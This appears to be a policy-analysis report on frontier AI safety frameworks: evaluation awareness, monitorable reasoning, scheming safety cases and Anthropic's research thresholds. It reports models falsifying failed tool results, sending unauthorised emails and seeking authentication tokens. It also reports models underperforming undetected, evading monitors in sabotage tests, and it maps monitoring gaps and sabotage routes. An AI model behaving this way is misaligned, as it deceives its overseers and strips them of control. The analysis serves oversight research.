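| Model | Mentioned a possible test, without reasoning | Mentioned a possible test, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
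| Claude Opus 4.5, early version | 12.7% | 17.1% |

Models often mentioned that they might be in a test and then carried on as though the task were real, so a mention does not necessarily mean that the model believed it. The rates of such mentions may also understate awareness. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being evaluated and did not always put it into words. The company has therefore started to look for signs of awareness in the model's internal activity as well as its writing, and to study what happens when researchers there suppress those signs.

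Comparing records helped to show how models recognise a test. To make the setting realistic, AISI imitated the tools and format of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Models could barely distinguish ordinary coding tasks run in this imitation from real use, and the best model was right 62 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. They could still recognise the sabotage scenarios, often because the tasks were unusually sensitive and the stakes were high. In the second round, all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked.

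More realistic tests cannot fully solve this problem, because tasks that would let a model do serious damage are unusual, which can make the model suspect a test. But Souly and colleagues point out that real tasks of the same kind should arouse the same suspicion. If a company asked a model to weaken its successor's tendency toward self-preservation, the model might suspect a test and behave as well as it had in AISI's scenario. This argument holds only while the suspicion lasts. A model that did such work every day for a year would have growing reason to think it was real, and a clean result from before that year might no longer apply.

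Besides setting a limit on sabotage, a decision rule could require evidence that the model still behaves well when it takes the task to be real. This matters because, in the Apollo and OpenAI study, the models' awareness of being tested affected how often they acted covertly. If that evidence is missing, the rule could treat the result as inconclusive and leave existing restrictions in place.

### Reasoning that monitors can read

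Much of the evidence above depends on a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Monitorability is how much a person or another model can learn from this text, and from the model's actions, about what the model is doing and why. Souly and colleagues tested GPT-5 without access to its reasoning and found no mention of testing. They warned that this result did not show that GPT-5 was less suspicious than the Claude models, because they could see less of its thinking.

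OpenAI has reported that monitorability fell with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) finds that Astra can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors detecting it, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected.

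These findings mainly show what the model can do, because the testers told it to evade the monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside text that seems to be about something else, and it thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

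The fall in flags is encouraging but hard to interpret, because monitorability fell too. If monitors caught 80 per cent of the older model's misbehaviour and 40 per cent of the newer model's, the number of flags would halve even if both models behaved equally badly. OpenAI's other alignment evaluations make it less likely that missed misbehaviour explains the fall, as does the fact that its monitors check actions as well as reasoning. But to rule this out, OpenAI would have to know how the share of misbehaviour its monitors catch had changed.

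The measure in the overview most relevant to delegation is a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". As described, the process can keep a model away from OpenAI's own staff, and so out of its research, before OpenAI considers releasing it publicly. The manager would have got a more direct answer about o3 from this process than from the 2025 framework. But the overview does not include the pass mark, so an outsider cannot tell which result would have blocked Astra.

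Future models may be harder to monitor because of their design. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between written words. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra than about competitors taking the technique further, until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

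Such a standard could support a separate trigger. For example, a company might let a model do safety research only if monitors catch at least a set share of the sabotage that testers instruct the model to attempt.

### What a safety case against scheming would need

A safety case is a structured, assessable argument that a system's risk is acceptable in a given use. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sets out what such an argument would need to cover for scheming. Its definition of scheming requires strategy as well as covertness and misalignment, so a single impulsive lie would not qualify. The harms it considers include sabotage inside the developer's organisation before any public release.

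They break the risk into three factors:

P(harm through scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes harm, if it schemes)

A developer can try to show that any one of these probabilities is small enough. Balesni and colleagues doubt that current methods could produce well-calibrated numbers, but the formula shows how strong each piece of evidence must be. Suppose a developer will accept a 0.1 per cent chance of harm, assumes that its model can scheme, and thinks that a schemer would succeed one time in ten. It must then show that the chance that the model schemes is below 1 per cent. If its initial estimate is 10 per cent and its test wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest models, a clean result is enough only if the test catches about 92 per cent of schemers. No study described here establishes a catch rate that high for models that conceal their sabotage.

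The paper proposes three core arguments and two supporting ones. The evidence now available supports them very unevenly.

| Argument | What the developer must show | Present evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot scheme | It fails well-designed tests of scheming reasoning while trying its best | Weak for the newest models: Astra could underperform undetected when told to |
| The model cannot cause the harm | It lacks the necessary abilities even with no safeguards | Hard to claim for a model that does useful research |
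| Safeguards prevent the harm | They hold against testers who are better at subverting them than the model | Lower monitorability weakens one safeguard |
| Tests would reveal scheming first | They cover varied situations and detect models that fake good behaviour | Clean AISI results, with awareness and coverage as open problems |
| Training is unlikely to produce scheming | Known causes of scheming are absent | Training can reduce covert actions, but the causes remain poorly understood |

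The first argument was still plausible in 2024, when Balesni and colleagues thought leading models were not quite capable of the necessary reasoning. Google DeepMind's tests of stealth and situational awareness are meant to measure abilities of this kind. The second argument is harder to make for research, because a model that can do useful safety research can also do it badly.

Both of these arguments depend on the model doing its best in tests. Balesni and colleagues suggest three ways to establish this. A developer could show that the model is unable to underperform strategically, watch its reasoning for signs that it intends to, or train it on examples of excellent performance so that it can no longer easily pretend to be incapable. The Astra results count against the first two, at least for that model. The third works best when the training examples closely resemble the test, which is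 difficult to arrange for a long research project because each step can take the model further from the examples. The examples also have to come from a person or system at least as capable as the model.

The AISI tests contribute most directly to the argument that testing would reveal scheming before deployment. This argument requires varied scenarios, accurate detection of faked good behaviour, and no later changes to the model that make scheming more likely. AISI tested early versions of several models, so a developer would have to show that the results also hold for the finished versions, and test again after further training.

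Balesni and colleagues would use this argument only to support the others, because they considered the science of alignment too young for the argument to be a core part of a safety case. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists the claim that a model has good values, with few signs of scheming, alongside claims about oversight and restricted access, without ranking them. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards as a whole are enough.

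## Anthropic's AI research threshold up to February 2026

From March 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic's policy required a safety case about misaligned goals for any model that could do the whole job of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic called this threshold AI R&D-4 (for research and development) and judged that neither Claude Opus 4.5 nor Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed it. By the time of Opus 4.6, it admitted that it was becoming hard to establish that a model had not crossed the threshold, and it wrote a safety case for Opus 4.6 under a separate promise.

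### From one threshold to two

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and matches them to what a model can do. Its first policy, from 2023, set an autonomy threshold that required stronger safeguards if a model could take early steps towards copying itself and surviving without human help. A model met this threshold if it passed at least half of a set of tasks. Version 2.0, in force from 15 October 2024, made the threshold a checkpoint that required only more testing and preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought these abilities needed ASL-3 safeguards.

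Version 2.0 also added a threshold for AI research. Anthropic said that a model able to do complex AI research independently might speed up AI development in unpredictable ways. Such a model would need tighter security, possibly at ASL-4 or above, and "additional safety assurances".

The new version also changed what counted as evidence. Staff now had to argue, using whatever tests they thought best, that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that good tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. A critic commented under the announcement that the trigger now depended on the personal judgement of two people. They were the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Jared Kaplan, who had just become Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. The critic later partly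 withdrew this, accepting that the 2023 policy had not fully specified its tests either, but still thought a rule based on passing half the tasks was more objective.

Version 2.1 split the AI research threshold in two on 31 March 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets out the resulting scheme:

| Level | What the model can do | What Anthropic had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Complete, on its own, a wide range of software tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours | Aim to be at or near ASL-3 security, publish an update and start testing for the full thresholds |
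| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Meet ASL-3 security and write an affirmative case on misaligned goals |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up the growth in effective computing power | Meet at least ASL-4 security; Anthropic also expected to require an affirmative case |

Despite its number, AI R&D-4 called for ASL-3 security, which protects a model's weights from most thieves, including criminal and terrorist groups. ASL-4 security would protect them from states as well. The split therefore set a lower level of security for an automated junior researcher than the "potentially ASL-4" of the 2024 announcement.

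Anthropic set a numerical threshold for AI R&D-5 but not for AI R&D-4. It estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year between 2018 and 2024. Better algorithms added a further factor of 2.8 a year, and improvements made after training a further factor of 3. Together, these multiply to about 35 a year. A model would reach AI R&D-5 if Anthropic observed or projected two years of such growth, which it rounded to a factor of 1,000, within one year.

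### Where evidence of scheming came in

In the affirmative case, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. The case would draw on evidence about the model's capabilities and alignment, and on safeguards such as monitoring. As in Anthropic's 2023 sketch, capability was the trigger, and evidence about scheming was considered only in the response. Whether a model triggered AI R&D-4 depended on whether it could do a junior researcher's whole job, not on whether it was honest or regularly sabotaged experiments.

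Under a capability trigger, the company must argue that a model is safe before anyone has caught it doing anything wrong. This order makes sense because a competent schemer may never fail a test of its motives.

But full automation is a late point to start, because a company can hand over much of its research while people still do the parts that models find hard. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) similarly criticizes a later Anthropic risk report, arguing that it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

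AI R&D-4 also did not directly limit what a model could do inside Anthropic. The security standard addressed theft of the model, so it offered little protection against a model that deliberately did its research badly. Anthropic might have limited delegation to make its affirmative case, but it did not define an acceptable level of risk. Its provisions for missing safeguards dealt with the ASL-3 standards and did not specify what would happen to a research model if the affirmative case failed.

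The policy was clearer about who decided. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgement on whether a model was far enough from a threshold, and had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, before deployment. They could also propose changes to the policy, which the board had to approve after consulting the trust. Anthropic had to publish the new version before it took effect, but with no minimum notice. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

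### Acting as though a model had crossed

The policy required Anthropic to show, after full testing, that a model was unlikely to reach any relevant threshold, even allowing for foreseeable improvements in how people used it. If Anthropic could not show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It then had to adopt the safeguards for that threshold and check whether the model might need the next level of safeguards as well.

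With this clause, Anthropic decided in advance how to handle ambiguous evidence. It expected to need the clause, noting that there might be a long period in which it could not show that a model was close to a threshold but also could not rule out the risk. The clause corresponds to the rule of the lab in the earlier worked example that restricts a model until the model passes.

Anthropic applied the clause to its CBRN-3 threshold when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this but could no longer rule it out, so it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. It did rule out that Opus 4 had reached AI R&D-4 or the next weapons threshold.

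These safeguards required Anthropic to defend the model against persistent attempts at misuse, and the company expected adequate security to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. It accepted this burden on uncertain evidence, as the clause required. But it had just made the security standard somewhat easier to meet. Version 2.2, in force from 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, whereas the previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the threats motivating ASL-3 did not warrant protection against either group.

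After the activation, any later model released with ASL-3 security would already meet half of the requirements attached to the AI R&D-4 threshold, and only the affirmative case would be new.

### How Anthropic judged Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it judged that the model was below the AI R&D-4 threshold but warned that confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder. It promised to write a sabotage risk report, to the standard AI R&D-4 required, for every future frontier model that exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, but not for Opus 4.5 itself. This test was easier to apply because comparing two models is simpler than determining whether a model can replace a researcher.

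Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. A team called Takeoff Intel assessed its research ability, and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticised the assessment before the two executives made their decision. In the model's system card, Anthropic reported results that had mostly passed the levels it had set for ruling out AI R&D-4:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Level set by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
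| Speeding up low-level code | 190 times, or 427 times with experimental tools | 100 times |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 34 times | 4 times |
| Small research projects like those done at Anthropic | 0.6124 | 0.6 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex tests | 65.83% | 90% |
| Harder software problems, used for the checkpoint | 21.24 of 45 solved | 22.5 of 45 solved |

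A score above one of these levels meant only that a model needed a closer look, not that it had crossed AI R&D-4. Anthropic had designed the tests so that a low score would rule the threshold out. Most of them could no longer rule it out, and Anthropic planned to drop those tests.

The last row is unusual. Opus 4.6 narrowly failed the checkpoint test, and the policy treated a model below the checkpoint as safely below both research thresholds, so Anthropic could have tried to end the inquiry there. It continued the inquiry, and it had already taken the steps that the checkpoint required.

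The decision came to depend mainly on a survey of 16 members of Anthropic's technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6, with three months of work on the tools around it, could more likely than not replace an entry-level researcher in their area. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had answered positively, some of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this. It concluded that each of the five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported the result as none out of 16.

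Checking inconsistent answers was reasonable, but Anthropic described follow-ups only with the people whose answers pointed towards crossing the threshold. If some of the 11 sceptics had also misunderstood the question, perhaps by imagining a more senior researcher, the follow-ups would not have revealed it. Anthropic also did not set in advance how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold. It broadly expected a model at AI R&D-4 to get many positive answers across most areas of the company's work, but people could disagree about whether five out of 16 is many.

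The sample was also small. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random from technical staff, a genuine result of none out of 16 would be compatible with up to about one in six technical staff believing that the model could do the job. In its review of Anthropic's later risk report, METR pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

Other evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion. Staff reported that Opus 4.6 struggled to manage week-long tasks, revise its plans when it learned something new and find simple solutions. Anthropic also found a significant number of real research tasks in its internal usage data that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. The threshold required *full* automation, so these lasting weaknesses are evidence that the model had not crossed it, even if it was much faster than a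 person at other work.

Anthropic nevertheless wrote that it was in "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult" and that the margin to the threshold was unclear. It considered it highly probable that models in the near future could cross the threshold. It also wrote that its case for ruling out a crossing was weaker than for any earlier model.

Evidence about scheming mattered to this decision in one indirect way, because the capability results would have been misleading if Opus 4.6 had been hiding its ability. Anthropic saw no sign of this, and thought it unlikely on mathematics and programming tasks because it had trained the model intensively to do well on them. Hidden ability is harder to rule out in ordinary work, where a model that held back on research would look to the people working with it like one that lacked taste or lost track of long projects. The survey found roughly these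 weaknesses, but they are also common in models with no hidden aims, so it is poor evidence for or against hidden ability.

Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff delegated parts of the assessment to Opus 4.6 itself, using it extensively to debug the systems that were testing it, fix problems and analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation in this way, and that teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand. Anthropic thought the risk was small for Opus 4.6 because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. That reasoning is partly circular if the model helped to produce the evidence, although outside testers and human reviewers supplied some of it.

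### What the sabotage risk reports claimed

In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to prepare for possible obligations under its policy, with reviews by an internal team and METR. The report found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that these models, acting on their own, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic meant the conclusion to also cover some future models, within stated limits. The LessWrong post *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* found the conclusion unsurprising but called the pilot the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model.

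The report on Opus 4.6 came out on 10 February 2026, a few days after the model's launch. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* covers cases in which a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions and so raises the risk of a later catastrophe. This is broader than scheming, because a model could also do such damage through an innocent mistake in important research. Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible", and based this on four claims:

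- Models trained with its current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently across situations.
- Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment.
- The model's limited ability to reason without writing its thoughts down, or to carry out long and complex plans, makes serious harm very difficult while monitoring is in place.

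The first claim relies heavily on experience. Earlier Claude models had been widely used without showing warning signs, and Opus 4.6 was similar to them. Anthropic accepted that this argument could not prove all its future models safe. It also asked Opus 4.5 to rate how much each environment used in reinforcement learning (training by reward) might encourage a model to seek power. No environment that Opus 4.5 managed to grade scored above 18 out of 100. This check would have provided little evidence if Opus 4.5 had the problem Anthropic was looking for.

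Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 in rare cases sent emails without permission, aggressively sought authentication tokens during trial use inside the company, and sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed. Falsifying a result conceals a failure from the user, so it comes close to scheming in the wide sense. Anthropic attributed the overall pattern to a model too eager to finish its tasks, and had seen no active attempt to mislead a monitor that could read the model's reasoning. This explanation fits the behaviour better than a hidden long-term plan does, but it is less reassuring for research, because a model eager to finish might invent the result of an experiment.

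The third claim depends on how well the model can deceive. In one test, SHADE-Arena, testers told Opus 4.6 to complete a suspicious side task while appearing to do only its main task. It succeeded 18 per cent of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning, more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic concluded that a model with this level of skill and a real hidden goal would almost certainly get caught. That is persuasive if the model needs many successes, but less so if it needs only one well-chosen act of sabotage, because an 18 per cent chance is not small. Anthropic designed another test to study this strategy of misbehaving very rarely, but had not managed to get the model's best performance on it and did not trust the results.

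Anthropic also cited exercises in which its auditing methods had to find models with planted flaws. In one exercise, an automated auditor identified seven of ten such models. One of the three it missed was a model that quietly underperformed at research, which is the flaw most relevant to delegated work.

The report describes eight routes to catastrophe. Four of them go directly through AI research at Anthropic:

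| Route | Harmful acts needed | Reliance on the model's lack of motive | Reliance on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | Many, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important experiments | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Planting weaknesses in code for later models to exploit | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting the next model's training data | Moderate number and complexity | Strong | Moderate |

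Monitoring does little against deliberately poor research because a model may not need to write down any reasoning to do worse work. Anthropic therefore relied mostly on its evidence that Opus 4.6 had no motive to hold back, which made evidence about scheming very important. If AISI or Anthropic's own testers had found Opus 4.6 repeatedly underperforming on safety research, Anthropic would have lost its main support for the low rating on this route.

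The rating also assumed limited delegation. Anthropic wrote that it did not commonly leave any critical part of its research to Claude without frequent human participation and review. It estimated that a model that selectively held back would be unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard. It expected this protection to weaken as it built automated safety researchers, but it did not name a level of delegation at which its argument would no longer hold.

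The monitoring also had gaps. An automated monitor checked at least 10 per cent of most employees' prompts to Claude Code after they were sent. People had to review code before it entered shared systems, but the automated review alongside this could not block a change. Anthropic's monitors did not cover every internal use of the model, and the company had not tested its monitoring from end to end.

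METR reviewed the argument externally in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), using an unredacted copy of the report and other internal material. It thought that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts. METR also reviewed a revised version it received on 3 March. It published both reviews together, recommended that readers use the review of the original version, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revision.

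An outside reviewer who can read redacted passages provides a real check, because the public cannot tell whether a redaction hides a weakness. But METR's reviews came out in March, more than a month after Opus 4.6 launched. They could improve the report and inform later decisions, but they did not affect whether Anthropic released the model or gave it research to do.

### Was the trigger honoured?

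According to Anthropic, the AI R&D-4 threshold was never reached, because it meant full automation and Opus 4.6 fell short of that. Anthropic also held that the sabotage risk report went beyond what the policy required. In its notice of 10 February, it said it did not want to rely solely on assessments that were more subjective than it would like. A company trying to avoid its commitments would probably not have volunteered a long report on how its model might sabotage it.

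The policy's wording supports a less generous reading. It required Anthropic to show that Opus 4.6 was far enough below the threshold, and otherwise to act as though the model had crossed it. An unclear margin is hard to reconcile with that standard. In May 2025, Anthropic treated similar uncertainty about weapons as a reason to apply this requirement. It compared the two cases in the Opus 4.6 system card, but this time it kept the formal finding that the model was below the threshold and wrote the report under a different commitment.

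That choice had little immediate effect on safeguards. If Anthropic had applied the clause, it would have needed ASL-3 security, which it had, and an affirmative case, which it wrote. The incentive to avoid declaring a demanding threshold hardly applied to AI R&D-4 itself, because its requirements were easy to meet by then. The larger burden of acting as though Opus 4.6 had crossed it would have been showing that the model was far enough from AI R&D-5, which required security against states.

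Timing is another difference. The policy allowed Anthropic to deploy a model above a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. Staff were using Opus 4.6 before its public release, and at launch Anthropic described the report as prepared but not yet published. The delay was only in publication if the argument was complete and the two executives had accepted it before deployment. If staff were still working out the argument, Anthropic had deployed the model before completing a safeguard that the policy would have required had the model crossed the threshold.

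Anthropic arguably met the requirement in substance but did not follow the clause. By its own description of the evidence, it could not show what the policy required it to show. It then did most of what the policy prescribed for that situation, without accepting that the policy required it. This matters because a company can more easily narrow or drop a promise made in a system card than a rule that only its board can change. The wording of Anthropic's promise already varied slightly between documents. In the system card, it covered frontier models "exceeding" Opus 4.5's capabilities, and in the notice of 10 February, it covered those "clearly exceeding" them.

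Neither reading makes much difference to delegation. Opus 4.6 was already working across Anthropic's research, model training and security, sometimes without a human operator, and formally crossing the threshold would not in itself have removed it from any of that work. The nearest thing to a rule on delegation is a statement in Anthropic's sabotage risk report that "just a handful of unambiguous detected sabotage attempts" could lead the company to remove the model from key uses, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely.

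A finding of scheming might therefore have changed what Anthropic let Opus 4.6 do. But "could" does not commit Anthropic to act, and Anthropic did not say how many attempts make a handful, who would decide that they were unambiguous, or how soon it would act. It had little time to turn the sentence into a rule under this policy, which it replaced with version 3.0 on 24 February, two weeks after publishing the report.

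## Anthropic's policy since February 2026

Since 24 February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required the company to publish a Risk Report covering any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, but it does not require the company to restrict the model if the findings are bad. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk is acceptable. The policy still contains promises to delay development, but they apply only to models far more capable than an automated junior researcher, and they depend on what competitors do.

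### What version 3.0 replaced

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops that commitment. For each capability threshold, it lists the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do and, in a second column, the measures Anthropic thinks all leading developers would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic promises to promote the measures in the second column but does not promise to follow them alone.

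Anthropic also dropped the requirement for an affirmative case on misaligned goals. GovAI notes that the nearest equivalent is now a recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, which applies at a much higher threshold than AI R&D-4.

Anthropic added two kinds of public document. One is the Risk Report, which it has to publish every three to six months. Each report has to state which thresholds Anthropic thinks it has crossed, whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry, and why it considers the remaining risk worth taking. Anthropic has to acknowledge any significant risk it thinks a model poses, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

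The other document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated public goals that Anthropic says are not "hard commitments". Anthropic can change the goals, but says it will try not to lower one just because it cannot reach it. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic completed one goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was an automated method that finds ways around Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined.

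Anthropic calls the goal most relevant to delegated research "eyes on everything". It would keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by employees or models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, Anthropic wants to be moving towards this by January 2027 and thinks automated research could arrive as early as the beginning of that year. The records might therefore still be incomplete when Anthropic most needs them.

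### The argument over the promise to pause

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic also said that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its uncertainty about whether models had crossed them gave other companies and governments little reason to act. The political climate had also turned against regulation. Some of the later safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had described its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined these safeguards loosely enough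 to comply easily, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, made the case in more detail. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that, within two years, its models would reach thresholds that required protection against states. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without stopping development, possibly for years. He also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone else to slow down. Nine months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it had no compelling evidence that the risk from biological weapons was high, so a company that stopped development on similar evidence might seem to be raising a false alarm.

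Karnofsky also described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. In his view, the old policy had worked best where its goals were ambitious but achievable. Protecting models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) had required many teams with other priorities to cooperate, and a publicly declared goal helped persuade them to do so.

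This is a good argument against promising security that nobody can build, but a much weaker one against limits on delegation. Anthropic could stop a suspect model from grading its successor's safety tests without halting development or needing any competitor to do the same. The affirmative case was also achievable, since Anthropic had just written a report to that standard for Opus 4.6. Risk Reports include much of the same material, and they cover every public model, whether or not it has crossed a threshold. But in the affirmative case Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, whereas in a Risk Report it can conclude that the risk is high and still defend going ahead.

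GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund reacted negatively at first but became more positive as they studied the policy. They thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also note that the escape clause had broadened since 2023, when it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.

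In a GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund write that Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option, partly because relying on the escape clause would tempt a company to argue that its own model added little risk. But they say Anthropic has reversed its approach. It used to start from strong future safeguards and lower them if competitors had weaker ones, while it now starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors do. They also suggest undemanding promises that Anthropic could have made on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability.

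Zvi considers the new policy a plan rather than a set of commitments, and thinks everything therefore depends on trusting Anthropic. He also worries that Anthropic no longer has to preserve its practical ability to pause. Without a working fallback, a company might be unable to withdraw its research model even if it wanted to.

Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, cites version 3.0 as one reason to doubt Anthropic. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by listing decisions that had disadvantaged the company, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological content aggressively. These decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but they don't resolve Calvin's objection, which is about what Anthropic has promised to do when the sacrifices are larger.

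Karnofsky concedes that nothing in version 3.0 forces Anthropic's roadmaps and Risk Reports to be good. He expects outsiders to compare companies' documents and embarrass the companies with poor ones. That could improve the documents, but outsiders can judge a company's treatment of a research model only by what the company reveals.

### The two thresholds for research models

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and two that matter for AI research:

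| | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Automated R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | People rely heavily on a model with wide access to sensitive systems, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |
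| What Anthropic plans | Describe the model's abilities and tendencies, Anthropic's monitoring and the overall risk in Risk Reports | Ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, systematic alignment assessments, better internal tests of safeguards, and Risk Reports with external review |
| What Anthropic recommends to the industry | A strong argument that models will not commit such sabotage | Strong arguments that outsiders, employees and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

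The misalignment threshold comes closest to a rule on delegated research. Whether a model meets it depends partly on how much access and responsibility the company gives the model, so a company could bring a model back below the threshold by reducing them. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to models used extensively inside AI companies. These models could manipulate the training of their successors or the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

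Anthropic's recommendations to the industry mention restricting what models can do internally, reviewing their code, monitoring them and gathering evidence that they lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage. Its own plan for this threshold describes measures without committing to them. Anthropic expects to meet the standard it recommends but does not guarantee it, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating its tests.

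The automated R&D threshold comes with more work for Anthropic, some of which, especially the records and the alignment assessments, would help to catch a scheming research model. Its recommendation on dangerous goals also deals directly with delegated safety research. Once models do much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers should consider carefully whether the models have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic already has reason to do so, since it used Opus 4.6 to debug that model's own tests. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report also includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment, which may find mistakes but is poor evidence that Claude is trustworthy.

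The policy gives no test for what counts as a strong argument, which, as Zvi points out, leaves Anthropic to judge its own. He expects that if a company stopped because its argument was too weak, the underlying problem would usually have made it stop anyway. He also complains that there is no gate before deployment, which slightly overstates the problem. The Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve relevant development and deployment decisions, but the policy sets no standard that a model must meet, so the officer can approve any model.

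### Autonomous research leads to disclosure

Under version 3.4, a Risk Report must cover all of Anthropic's public models. It must also cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research could significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

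This clause links delegation directly to an obligation, and it applies before the public can use the model. GovAI welcomes the coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before release. But the clause only requires Anthropic to publish an assessment. Anthropic does not have to finish it before the model starts work, and no result would require Anthropic to give the model narrower tasks.

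The disclosure can also come late. Each report describes the situation on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may follow six months later. Anthropic could therefore deploy a model just after one report's cut-off date and not cover it in a full report for about seven months. A separate rule shortens this wait for some models by requiring Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public. The 30 days start at that determination, even if the model began its research earlier.

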